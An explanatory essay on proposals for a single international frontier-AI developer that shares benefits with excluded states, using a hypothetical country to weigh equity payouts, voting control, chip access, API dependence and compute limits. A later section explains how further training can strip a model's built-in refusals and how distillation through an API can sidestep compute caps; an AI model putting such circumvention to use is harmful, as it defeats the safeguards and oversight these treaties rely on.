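# A permanent monopoly on frontier AI development with guaranteed access for all states

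## What the arrangement reserves and what it shares

A permanent monopoly on frontier AI development is an arrangement in which one international body alone may build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Every state forbids its own companies and laboratories to compete, and the ban has no end date. No such body exists, but researchers have published designs for something close to it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, sketched one, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty for another, on the model of the satellite organisation Intelsat. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do any economically useful work that people do.)

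Under such designs, the consortium that develops frontier AI usually promises the states that do not develop it the use of its models, computing power, or a share of its earnings. Guaranteed access is a binding promise of this kind, and an excluded state is one that may use the consortium's AI but may not do frontier development itself. The question is whether guaranteed access can make up for an excluded state's permanent loss of the freedom to develop frontier AI.

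Ruritania is a hypothetical excluded state with forty million people, a good technical university, a few data centres and a language that few people abroad speak. It may run the consortium's models in its hospitals and ministries, and its firms may build products on them. It may also keep training specialised systems, such as software that reads medical scans or flags card fraud, which Hausenloy and colleagues would not restrict. It may not train a general model above an agreed size or substantially improve a frontier model. If its university finds a better training method, Ruritania needs the consortium's permission to try it at scale. In return, the treaty promises Ruritania some combination of models, computing power and money.

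### Training, running and the legal limit

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by feeding it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks it a question. Fine-tuning, which comes between the two, is a shorter round of training on extra data that adapts an existing model to a task or a language.

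A developer can let others use a model through an application programming interface (API) or by giving them the weights. With API access, the weights stay on the developer's machines, users send requests over a network, and the developer can end the service. Recipients of the weights can run and alter the model on their own hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes development by an American-led alliance, considers one intermediate arrangement, in which a licensed organisation in each participating state would receive the model and sell API access to local users.

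A ban on frontier development needs a limit that inspectors can check. Both MAGIC and Forethought's treaty set it in compute, the processing power used in training, because chips are physical and capability is hard to judge before a model exists. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. One chip performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take almost 32 years to reach that limit, while a thousand such chips would take less than twelve days. Forethought's limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take a hundred thousand of the same chips about four months.

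Neither number can stay fixed forever. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If that pace held for seven years, which is far from certain, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take under 10²¹, or twelve days on a single chip. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the threshold over time. Under a permanent monopoly, a state that gives up work only a few giant companies can afford today may find two generations later that the ban covers work a university department could do.

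Other proposals differ in who may build frontier AI. Forethought's draft would give one body a temporary monopoly, with a new settlement required within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban everyone from training above 10²⁴ FLOP until the dangers are under control, while existing AI stays in use. Licensing would let many builders continue under common standards, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a version in which an international organisation certifies whole states and the certified states restrict AI trade with the rest.

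Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared an international monopoly with a non-proliferation regime and a regime built on verification, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. Other arrangements can also include benefit sharing. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) limits everyone's training and still has an article on spreading the benefits of safe AI. Givers and recipients face the same prohibition under a universal cap, but under a monopoly the promised benefits have to compensate recipients for a prohibition that does not apply to the givers' project.

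### Why the ban and the promise come together

The case for exclusivity starts with competition, which gives a developer a reason to skimp on testing when rivals are close behind. Hausenloy and colleagues expect less safe designs to win in an open market because they are more capable and sell better. A developer without rivals can pause, and Forethought thinks that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable once AI begins to speed up its own development. Forethought also expects a single project to protect its weights from theft more easily. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that inspecting finished systems comes too late, because a model might gain dangerous abilities during training, which is why the arrangement bans outside development rather than only auditing it.

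On its own, though, the ban gives other states strong reasons to cheat or stay out. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) explains how sharing might change those incentives. A state that expects to lose everything by coming second will take risks to come first. If it can count on a portion of the winner's gains, it may do better by cutting its own spending than by entering an uncertain race. Forethought applies the same reasoning to states that could steal weights or cut corners on safety, arguing that they should gain enough from the arrangement not to undermine it. Some benefits, such as a new drug design or a proof, also cost almost nothing to share with one more country.

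So each half of the arrangement needs the other, at least in theory. Dennis and colleagues add that the promise has to be credible and has to cover the right things. Some formal models of AI races imply that sharing the technology itself can bring a lagging state closer to the leader, and so tempt it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

The main objection is that users depend on the builder. Dennis and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to sharing, point out that a leading state could go back on its commitments after other states had planned around them, leaving those states more vulnerable than if it had promised nothing. It could also attach conditions, such as a requirement to use only the provider's cloud services. *Sovereign AI* (2025) records that governments already have this worry about foreign suppliers. Dependence on a foreign supplier disrupted access in June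 2026, when the United States government ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person used its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, including allied governments.

A customer who loses one supplier today can turn to a competitor or to a model whose weights are public. Under the monopoly, the consortium has no competitor at the frontier, and nobody is allowed to become one. The consortium is a treaty body with many members, not a company under one government's orders, and better rules might well make an abrupt cut-off rarer. But it would have to be a much more reliable supplier than today's companies to leave Ruritania equally safe.

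### The right to build and the ability to build

Ruritania loses the right to build a frontier model, even if it could never have built one. The right to build is the legal freedom to do frontier development, while the ability to build is having the chips, people and knowledge that the work takes. A state can have either without the other.

Most states have the right to develop frontier AI but lack the ability. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) observed that the cost of development puts it beyond many societies, and the gap has not closed. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and a cluster of 100,000 chips, the standard scale for frontier work in 2026, requires three to five billion dollars in capital. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the compute behind frontier AI at about ninety per cent,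 and they see no other state on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

For the next few years, the right is worth little to Ruritania by itself. Its value over a longer period is less clear. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls fast. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a model that took tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be trained for single-digit millions in 2026. A determined state could therefore build an older model, but never a current one. States can also pool their money. But a ban on building erodes the ability to build, because researchers who want to work at the frontier have to move to the consortium, and those who stay never learn how to run a large training project. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that members restrict exports of advanced chips to states that stay outside or break the rules. If the arrangement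 broke down after thirty years, Ruritania would regain its right immediately but might need a decade before it could use it.

### What a builder has that a user may lack

Building frontier AI can give a state secure supply, a say over design and values, bargaining power, income and skills, and equal standing. Using AI built elsewhere may also bring some of these benefits, depending on the terms. These benefits are a fair test of any promise of access, including governments' older promises about reactor fuel and satellites.

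The security of Ruritania's supply depends on how long its hospitals and power grid could carry on if the consortium stopped serving them. With API access, that may be no time at all. Weights on Ruritanian machines are much safer, since nobody can recall them, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that countries without specialised chips can download smaller versions that run on ordinary servers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running open or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many governments could afford. But the weights will become outdated. Competing companies now release new open models every few months, whereas after the ban only the consortium could release new ones near the frontier. Countries that build their own models don't have a perfectly secure supply either, since even the United States and China rely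 on foreign lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

Whoever trains a model also decides what it learns from, which languages it handles well and what it refuses to do. Dennis and colleagues use the term technological self-determination for a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its people's values and needs, without undue outside control. A state can have some of this capacity without developing frontier models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) mentions SEA-LION, a Singaporean government model that reportedly does better on Indonesian languages than leading corporate models, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of fine-tuning an open model for a national language at a few million dollars. But a fine-tuned model still starts from the original developer's choices. Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds vote to set constraints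 on the model's character and to decide when to deploy it, and counts influence over such decisions among the benefits of membership. Non-member states would have no vote and would adapt the model they were given.

Bargaining power may be the easiest to overlook, because a state can have it without building anything. Forethought suggests that democracies other than the United States could threaten to start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that took on Boeing, to win a place in the American project. A state that signs the treaty loses this threat, because it has renounced building for ever, and must rely on other leverage in later negotiations over prices or quotas. The Netherlands would still have its lithography machines, but Ruritania would have very little, and the consortium could ask for political favours, as oil producers sometimes do.

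The money looks easier to replace. A treaty can assign excluded states a share of the profits, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who say most of the economic value comes from running models rather than training them. On that view, a country falls behind mainly by failing to use AI. Skills are harder to transfer. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. They learn by doing the work, and their know-how spreads to students and other firms nearby. Ruritania could negotiate for posts inside the consortium, but it would then have to get those people to return.

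Equal standing depends on a state's legal status, regardless of what the state receives. Forethought concedes that its proposed list of founding members is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal in a similar way, because it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and promises the others peaceful nuclear technology. A development monopoly need not take this form. If the ban binds the United States and China as firmly as every other state, and all states govern the consortium together, then no state builds frontier AI on its own and none has a higher legal rank. Whether states would be equal in practice depends on who holds the votes, who hosts the data centres and who could leave with the model weights.

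## Published plans for a single developer that shares benefits

The two plans that describe a single developer in detail offer very different benefits to a state that gives up frontier development. Under MAGIC, the state would share in whatever the consortium discovers, once the consortium judges the discovery safe to release. Under "Intelsat for AGI", Forethought's plan, it would get a small block of equity and the chance to buy API access. Both plans attach conditions to these benefits, and before agreeing, a state would want to know who decides whether it has met them.

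### MAGIC

Under the plan proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, signatories ban large training runs at home and share the benefits. States that don't sign get no share and face export controls on chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment. A state that wanted a share would therefore have to join and give up large training runs of its own.

Each signatory would order its cloud-computing companies to block training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because those companies already track the size of such jobs. They also sketch a version with two limits. Runs above the lower limit would need audits and reports to the national government, and only runs above the higher one would be illegal. The 10²⁴ limit was strict even in 2023. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, GPT-4, which the American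 developer OpenAI released that March, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit.

The benefits a signatory receives depend on what the consortium can make safely. The consortium would begin with systems about as capable as the largest models of 2023 and try to rebuild them in a form that people can understand and prove safe. If that worked, it would move slowly to more capable systems; otherwise, it would stop building and wait for new ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific results, such as a cure for cancer or an extension of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose AI would come later, if at all, and there would be no large profits to divide until then.

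Ruritania could therefore keep its side of the treaty for twenty years and receive very little, without anyone breaking a promise. This is sensible for safety, because a consortium that owed its members an annual dividend would have a reason to hurry. But it means that members are promised only a fair share of whatever benefits arise, which is less than guaranteed access.

The plan is also vague about how benefits would be divided. Hausenloy and colleagues call for a mechanism to distribute them equitably, which could mean equally, by population, by need or by contribution. In some versions, members could use a "compute bank", a central stock of processing power that they would access remotely while its operators monitored what they ran. The plan sets no quotas, prices or order of priority for using it. It is also unclear whether a member that deployed a general-purpose model would hold the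 weights or send requests to the consortium. The main facility probably could not answer those requests itself, because its sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks.

Secrecy would also limit what Ruritania learns. Staff, including any Ruritanians, would face prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. The consortium would vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, even in signatory countries, because a method for achieving the same ability with a smaller model could also make the largest models much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many states might join without seeing the research, and expect the economic benefits and greater safety to be reason enough.

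The plan gives no particular body the power to withdraw the benefits. Signatories would check one another's compliance, and a signatory that broke the rules would face the same export controls as an outsider. But the plan has no voting rule, no procedure for deciding whether a state has broken the rules, and no appeal. In practice, the decision would probably fall to the few states that make advanced chips and the machines used to make them, since they could stop shipping them. Hausenloy and colleagues say their short paper leaves aside political feasibility and legislation, but it could still have set out the treaty's terms without addressing whether states would sign it.

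*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, from the same year, has a similar gap. Its article on benefits only commits states to collaborate on establishing measures for sharing them, so states would negotiate those measures after they had already accepted the limits on training.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought proposes a far more specific plan in a research note, which it presents as work in progress and expects to be wrong in many details. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Any other government, including those of France, India and Brazil, could join by buying equity and accepting the rules, unless the existing members voted to keep it out.

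The monopoly would allow exceptions. A member could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Forethought most wants to keep that ability within the project.

Ruritania could also stay outside and still benefit, as a non-member "in good standing". To qualify, it must verifiably not have tried to train above the limit without permission, and it must not have carried out cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against member countries. The limit would leave it a good deal of room at first, since 10²⁷ FLOP is fifty times what GPT-4 took. In return, the draft treaty offers:

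- a fraction of the project's profits;
- the ability to buy API access to models that the project has chosen to open, and to trade for new products that AI develops;
- commitments not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its soil;
- a fair share of "newly-valuable resources".

The draft treaty's API clause is weaker than Forethought's summary of the plan suggests. The summary includes "cheap restricted API access" for non-members, but the treaty omits the word "cheap". No clause sets a price, a minimum volume or a notice period before a cut-off, or requires the project to open its best model. The project could deliberately sell access to a model much weaker than its best. Forethought lists as one advantage of a monopoly that the developer could speed up uses of AI with less economic and military value. That may be wise, but a model that lags in commercially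 valuable work is worth less to Ruritania's firms.

Ruritania could not easily run large models at home either, because only members may buy frontier chips. Forethought gives Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, as an example of a restricted chip. A non-member would depend on the API for anything that needs such hardware.

If members kept the commitment on sovereignty, it could matter more to a small state than any dividend. The clause on resources is harder to value because Forethought doesn't define the resources or say what a fair share of them would be.

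The penalty for losing good standing would become more severe over time. Members would cut the offending country out of all AI-related trade, which today would mean chips, cloud services and some software. Once AGI exists, almost every product would probably be AI-related, so the penalty would come close to a general embargo.

### What the equity would pay

Forethought reserves ten per cent of the equity for countries in good standing. Half of it goes out equally, country by country, and half goes out by population. If N countries share it and their combined population is P, a country with p people holds

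share = 5% ÷ N + 5% × (p ÷ P)

With 190 countries and 8.2 billion people, a state of 50 million gets 0.026 per cent from the equal half and 0.030 per cent from the population half, or about 0.057 per cent altogether. Suppose that the project distributes a profit of $1 trillion in one year, which is more than any company has ever earned. The state would receive about $568 million, or $11 a head. The equal half favours small countries, as the same calculation shows for other populations:

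| Population | Share of equity | Payment from $1 trillion | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.027% | $269 million | $269 |
| 40 million (Ruritania) | 0.051% | $507 million | $13 |
| 50 million | 0.057% | $568 million | $11 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.880% | $8.8 billion | $6 |

The $507 million would be useful to Ruritania's government. It would more than cover a national facility for running AI models, but Ruritania, as a non-member, could not buy frontier chips for it. Divided among Ruritania's citizens, the money comes to thirteen dollars each, which is close to nothing for someone who has lost their job to an AI system. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would receive $520 billion, or roughly $1,500 per American, though it would also have put up more than half of the capital.

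A larger profit would raise every figure in proportion, so $10 trillion would bring Ruritania about $127 a head. But the project can choose how much profit to pay out, and no clause obliges it to pay any. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The project could reinvest all its profit for years to pay for them. A share of revenue, or a fixed annual payment, would be much safer for an excluded state.

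The formula also gives countries a small reason to want others to lose their good standing. If 40 of the 190 countries lost it, each remaining country's equal portion would rise by more than a quarter.

### Who could take the benefits away

The project decides whether a country is in good standing by a two-thirds vote, with votes proportional to equity. The United States has 52 per cent and the other eight founders have 15 per cent between them. Together they have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. If all the equity counts, the founders could strip Ruritania of its standing, or amend the treaty and abolish the ten per cent, even if every other shareholder objected, but neither decision could pass without the United States.

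It is also unclear whether two-thirds must vote to remove a country's standing or to confirm it. If confirmation requires a two-thirds vote, the United States could deny standing to any country by withholding its votes.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing weights, constraining the model's values and changing the treaty. API prices, dividends and the compute limit are not listed as major decisions, so on a plain reading the United States alone could set them. If it lowered the limit below 10²⁷ FLOP, Ruritania's university would lose the compute allowance that made the deal tolerable.

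Forethought acknowledges this, but argues that American control of most decisions makes the project quicker and politically possible, and that the most likely alternative is American dominance without partners. Compared with that alternative, even a revocable share is a gain for Ruritania. The comparison is less favourable to the plan if other countries could have built a rival project, or if competing developers would have sold Ruritania the same models anyway.

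The US share of the votes could exceed its 52 per cent share of the equity. Companies may hold equity but cannot vote, and Forethought lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that the reserved ten per cent may carry no votes either. If so, and if companies buy 12 of the 23 per cent on sale, only 78 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold exactly two-thirds of that, enough to take every major decision alone as well.

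Forethought's fuller proposal has three safeguards against this. Major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. "If technically feasible", the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. None of these safeguards appears in the draft treaty. Much would depend on whether they worked against the United States, which would host half of the computing power.

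Even if they did, they would protect the founders from the United States but do nothing for Ruritania, which would have no kill switch and no part of the weights. A kill switch that reassures Canada could also cut off Ruritania's hospitals. The reserved equity would not give Ruritania a seat on the board of governors, which Forethought's plan opens to countries with more than one per cent of the investment. Even a country of 1.4 billion people would not qualify through its reserved shares alone. If the project raised $1 trillion, a seat would cost Ruritania more than $10 billion.

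### Chips and existing AI instead of dividends

A state might prefer hardware to a dividend, since it could then run models on its own territory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency that would set safety standards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make the most advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that met those standards. A state would keep its right to build AI as long as it supervised its developers properly. If it fell short, it could correct its supervision and buy chips again.

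The threat works because advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a state can't protect itself by stockpiling them. The paper also considers chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed digital certificate. This is meant to disable smuggled chips, but a supplier could also use it to switch off chips that Ruritania had bought legally.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines this with a joint frontier project for the United States, its allies and leading AI companies, which would later absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. The proposal is modelled partly on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Partners in that programme belong to three tiers, which reflect how much they paid, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. Under a similar arrangement, a country like Ruritania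 would probably enter in the bottom tier or not at all.

Scher and colleagues propose having no frontier developer, so there would be no frontier profits to share. Countries would instead be rewarded for joining the agreement with permission to own AI chips and run existing AI under supervision. Parties could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, because a country might build up a chip industry and then leave. States outside the agreement could at first rent chips or use models over a network, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could forbid this too.

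Parties to the agreement would still need a declared and monitored facility for any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training runs above 10²² FLOP, which those sixteen chips could perform in about a week, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods from an approved list. Further training of models that predate the agreement could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his colleagues work, keeps the requirement for approval by both countries' inspectors.

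If Ruritania's university wanted to train a medium-sized language model, the United States and China would both have to agree. Ruritania might find it easier to train medical software, because the coalition's technical body could make exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles, even above the 10²⁴ FLOP at which other training becomes illegal. Either superpower could veto an exception. The plan is fairer than Forethought's in that the same training limits bind both superpowers, but it is riskier for a state on bad terms with either of them, since each can refuse alone.

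The chips would at least be in Ruritania, so a diplomatic quarrel would not by itself stop its hospitals from running a model they already had. However, Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation as a possible verification method, and this would let the council disable chips if it could not verify what they were doing.

A stricter monopoly could run AI as well as develop it. The consortium would then hold most of the world's AI chips and give each state a quota of computing power. If quotas were set by population, Ruritania would be entitled to almost 0.5 per cent, nearly ten times its share of Forethought's equity. But it could not run even a mediocre large model on its own machines, and the consortium could see everything Ruritania ran.

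### How long the bans would last

None of these plans argues for a permanent ban, though some could produce one by default. MAGIC has no end date and no procedure for leaving, so its falling compute limit would keep widening the ban unless the signatories repealed it. The Secure Chips Agreement has no fixed term either, but a state can end its own exclusion by meeting the standards.

Scher and colleagues think their limits might have to last for decades. Before lifting them, governments might require years of success in making AI systems do what their developers intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. The ban could then be replaced by something like a consortium. Because the council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

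Only Forethought's plan sets a deadline for ending exclusivity, and its reasons for exclusivity support a temporary monopoly. Being able to pause while AI speeds up its own development is a reason to control development during that dangerous period, but it gives little support to a ban that continues for generations afterwards. An advocate of a permanent monopoly would have to show that outside development stays too dangerous even after the consortium has learned to build AI safely.

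The deadline is also less firm than it looks. It falls five years after AGI or in 2045 at the latest, and an expert committee may decide when AGI has arrived. Forethought does not specify who appoints the committee, whether non-members take part in the negotiations, or what happens if the negotiations fail. If the interim treaty lapsed, every state would regain its right to build, so the members would have a strong reason to offer Ruritania better terms. If it stayed in force until the members agreed on a replacement, the United States could make it permanent by never agreeing to one.

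## What can be shared without passing on the ability to build

A consortium that wants to remain the only frontier developer has to judge how useful each benefit it might offer would be to Ruritania, and how much it would help Ruritania build a rival system. Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into a share of the money AI earns, the use of finished AI systems, and the resources that developers need to make them. They were writing mainly about poorer countries in a competitive market, where helping a country build its own AI is one of the attractions of sharing, whereas under a monopoly it is the main danger.

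### Money, systems and resources

Sharing the proceeds passes on the least ability to build. Ruritania could spend a dividend on AI services, nurses or debt repayment, though not on a model that the consortium refuses to sell. Dennis and colleagues note that this freedom can make cash worth more to a recipient than goods of the same price. But cash also buys chips and researchers, so a dividend is harmless to the monopoly only while someone controls chip sales, as Forethought's plan would. The payer can stop future payments but can't recover past ones. Dennis and colleagues also describe a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies. Its value would rise as those companies grew, which would give Ruritania some insurance against losing its export industries to automation.

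Access to systems comes in several forms. A finished application, such as a tutor or a program that reads scans, does little beyond what its designers planned. API access lets Ruritanian firms build their own products. The consortium could also let customers fine-tune a model on its servers. Ruritania would supply examples of its language and tax law, and the consortium would run the extra training and keep the resulting weights. Ruritania's engineers would learn how to prepare data and judge results, but if the service ended, they would keep their examples and lose the adapted model. If the consortium instead released a model's weights, Ruritania could go on running the model whatever the consortium did.

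Developing AI requires compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. The consortium could rent out compute over a network or allow Ruritania to own chips. The provider can adjust or withdraw remote compute as needed, which Dennis and colleagues list as an advantage, but this is a disadvantage for a hospital that depends on it. They also distinguish services that give customers almost direct control of the hardware from services that come with ready-made tools. Engineers learn more about running large systems when they have direct control, but their work is probably harder to supervise.

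Each of these resources is much less useful without the others. This makes a development agency's work harder, but it also means a monopolist can share data and training courses fairly freely as long as it controls the chips. Courses may also add little ability in the recipient country, since the people trained may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

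The table ranks forms of sharing by how much ability to build they pass on, from least to most. The order is a judgement, because there is no unit for measuring this.

| Form | What the state receives | What it can do without the consortium's continuing help | Ability to build gained | How easily the supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | A dividend or grant | Buy whatever is for sale | Almost none while others control chip sales | Future payments only |
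| Finished applications | Products for set tasks | Run any installed copies | Almost none | At once if they run on the consortium's servers |
| API access | Answers from a general model | Keep its own software and stored answers | Some skills, and material for training | At once |
| Customisation on the consortium's servers | A model adapted to its needs | Keep its examples | Practice in fine-tuning | At once, and the adapted model goes too |
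| Remote compute | Time on distant chips | Keep whatever it has downloaded | Practice in training | At once |
| Chips on national soil | Hardware | Run or train any model it holds | Large | Over years, as chips age, unless they have a remote switch |
| Released weights | The model | Run, study and alter it | Largest, if it also has chips | Only updates can stop |

The last two rows are debatable, because a state with chips can train a model from scratch, and weights are useless without chips. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the weights contain the result of a training run that Ruritania could never have paid for.

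Forms of access further down the table are mostly more secure, but they also pass on more of the ability to build. The consortium therefore has most reason to refuse the forms that Ruritania could best rely on in a quarrel. Money already in the bank and an installed program that reads scans are exceptions, because they are secure without passing on that ability. The formula for a new drug is better still, because Ruritania can keep it for ever and it reveals nothing about how to train AI. The consortium could safely make irrevocable promises about all of these, but none would replace the general model that Ruritania's ministries use every day.

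### How use turns into development

Anyone who holds a model's weights can continue its training. If the consortium used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model and Ruritania added 10²⁴, Ruritania would own the resulting model after doing about a thousandth of the training. A compute limit that counted only the new training would miss almost all the compute used to make the model. Further training can add skills and remove the refusals that the developer built in. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, therefore calls for restraining models that are safe as they stand but could be modified into dangerous ones.

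Sharing the weights with only a few trusted governments would not help much. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable disk. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a small group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

A user without a model's weights can still train a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. Ruritania's university might write a million questions about law, medicine and programming, send them through the API and store the replies. It would then train a smaller model on its own chips, adjusting the weights to bring the model's answers closer to the stored ones. The smaller model would gradually come to imitate the consortium's, though usually only in the skills the questions covered.

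The university would still need chips and some competence, but it would save much of the cost of collecting expert answers. Dennis and colleagues describe a related effect with synthetic data, which is artificial text generated for training. Producing good synthetic data requires a powerful model, so developers who already have one can make better data and extend their lead. API access lets an outsider use such a model to make training data too. As with fine-tuning, the computing used to train the original model doesn't count towards the outsider's limit.

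The consortium could forbid distillation in its terms of service, cap the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns. But a country of forty million people might well send millions of requests a day for ordinary reasons, so a cap low enough to prevent distillation by a whole state could easily interfere with normal use. The country's hospitals would also have good reason to store the answers, since a doctor who followed a model's advice may have to explain it later.

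Chips raise the same problem, because large-scale inference needs the same advanced chips as frontier training, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes. Suppose Ruritania owned 10,000 chips for running models, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. If it used them for training instead, it would pass MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, but would need more than three years to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷. The purchase would therefore be alarming under MAGIC's limit but tolerable under Forethought's, at least until better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model.

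Ideally, monitoring equipment would distinguish training from inference without revealing anything else. Barnett says that this equipment has to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states before anyone can rely on it. Until then, he would limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and promote remote access, which keeps the hardware in a few large data centres that inspectors can easily find. But if Ruritania relied on remote access, a dispute could hurt it the same afternoon, whereas the harm would take years if it had its own chips.

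### When the product can do the research

Nuclear suppliers can more easily share their product without passing on the ability to make it. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. A state can burn imported fuel for decades without learning how to enrich uranium. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which can be used in bombs, but extracting it requires a reprocessing plant. A capable AI model, however, can help design its own successor. Its users can ask it to write training code, suggest experiments or look for cheaper methods.

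It is hard to say how far this has gone, because most of the evidence comes from the developers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Progress has probably not increased by as much as the volume of code. By September, Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026), though the significance of that figure depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as leading.

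Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, a public test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were scoring near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one, but it is a large part of a research assistant's work.

The best check so far comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. In November 2026 they concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence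 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with low confidence. On those figures, AI assistance alone would have made Anthropic roughly 1.7 times as fast.

METR's estimate still rests on Anthropic's data and on the company's own index of test scores, which covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its case, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A consortium would have the same worry about publishing its methods and more power to act on it.

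For now, sharing access to AI models passes on little of the ability to build them. Anthropic's researchers use its models mainly as assistants, and METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. An assistant that makes an expert team twice as fast does much less for a country with hardly any experts. This would change if models could do the work alone, because buying access would then be like hiring a research staff. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic says that AI systems may be able to design and train more capable successors "in the near future".

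Copies of a finished model could give Ruritania a large research staff. Barnett notes that a finished frontier model needs only a few chips to run. If each copy takes eight, Ruritania's 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies continuously. The copies would still need chips for their experiments, and Ruritania would still need a big cluster for a final training run, so the compute limit would still have some effect at first. But the copies could look for ways to reduce the compute needed for that run.

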